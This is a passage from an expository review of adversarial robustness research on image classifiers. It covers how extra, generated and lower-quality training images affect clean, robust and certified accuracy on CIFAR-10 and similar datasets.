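Prach and Lampert found signs that CIFAR-10 resembles their constructed task. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only these reached about 85% clean accuracy. Like the last coordinate in the constructed task, these faint features are useful for recognising new images and easy for an attacker to alter. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation. A robust network given only these reached a certified accuracy of 64% on training images and 31% on test images.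 Training without altered copies of the images raised certified accuracy on the training images to 97%. These strong features are therefore enough to fit the training images robustly but of little use for recognising new ones.

They also trained on up to a million generated images. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains shrank when the network stayed the same size. A fixed Lipschitz constant is probably not the reason, because another group's network with the same restriction reached 78.1% using a million generated images and a more careful design. Generated images also seem to help certified training much as they help adversarial training. In preliminary tests for *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), the best mixture was 30% real and 70% generated images, the same as Wang, Pang and colleagues had used.

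### Extra data that lowered robust accuracy

In one well-documented case, a larger dataset made a robust network worse. Uesato and colleagues took images from 80 Million Tiny Images whose search terms matched the CIFAR-10 classes, ranked those in each class by an ordinary classifier's confidence, and added the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class to the training data. The first row of the table shows TRADES without extra images, and the last column shows robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

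| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 52.6% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% | 61% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% | 62% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% | 63% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points. Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to the lower-ranked images, many of which did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The last column supports them. Attacks overturned about the same share of correct answers in every row, so the network trained on 500,000 images was hardly easier to fool on the images that it recognised. It simply recognised fewer. If the extra images had forced the network to become steeper, one would expect attacks to succeed more often. (The images it still recognised may have been easier ones, which could hide a small loss of stability.)

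Carmon and colleagues added the same number of images from the same collection and gained 7 points. They chose theirs with a classifier that could also reject an image as belonging to none of the ten classes. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the network and the attack, but together they show that 500,000 extra images are not harmful in themselves.

Suppose that in the Gaussian problem, only a share α of the unlabelled examples contain any information about the class, and the rest are noise. The useful part of the average shrinks to α times its former size while the noise stays the same, so the learner needs 1/α² times as many examples in total, or about four times as many if half are irrelevant. Adding more examples still helps, and Carmon and colleagues proved that high robust accuracy remains possible for any fixed α. On CIFAR-10, they found clear gains even when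 half of the added images were chosen at random from the collection.

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) is the most direct test of data quality. The researchers recorded how often a network classified each training image correctly under attack during training, and called images with low scores low-quality. They then trained new networks after removing either the lowest-quality images or the same number of random images, so dataset size could not explain any difference between the results.

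Removing random images quickly lowered robust accuracy. But when the lowest-quality images were removed first, plain adversarial training lost less than a point of robust accuracy with up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, removed. On CIFAR-10, removing the very worst images raised robust accuracy above that of the full dataset. Removing the lowest-quality 30% or so of CIFAR-10 also eliminated robust overfitting, which usually persisted when the same number of images were removed at random.

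These results do not mean that collecting less data would work as well, because Dong and colleagues needed networks trained on the full dataset to find out which images to remove. The definition of quality is also specific to adversarial training. In ordinary training, the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the other half. Low-quality images often look ambiguous, but most are not mislabelled.

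The quality of generated images also affects robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the number of images at one million and changed only how many steps the diffusion model took to produce each one. With 5 steps, the images scored poorly on the standard measure of realism, and robust accuracy was 57.8%. With 20 steps, it was 63.4%. Even the poor images helped, since robust accuracy was 54.4% without generated images. The generator's training data matters too. On Tiny ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while a million from one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%.

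When researchers used more images but kept their source and selection the same, robust accuracy rose or levelled off. It fell when the added images were a poor match for the task or took up too large a share of the training. None of these experiments shows that adding equally good images makes a robustly trained network less robust.

Low-quality images might still do harm by forcing the network's output to change steeply in particular places. Dong and colleagues suspected that such images lie close to the boundary between classes, so that an attacker's possible changes to images of different classes produce overlapping regions. These regions cannot overlap in pixel values in the CIFAR-10 training set, apart from a few faulty images. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of at least 0.212 between the other images of different classes, and two regions overlap only if their images are within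 about 0.063 of each other. The overlap would have to occur in the features that the network extracts from the images.
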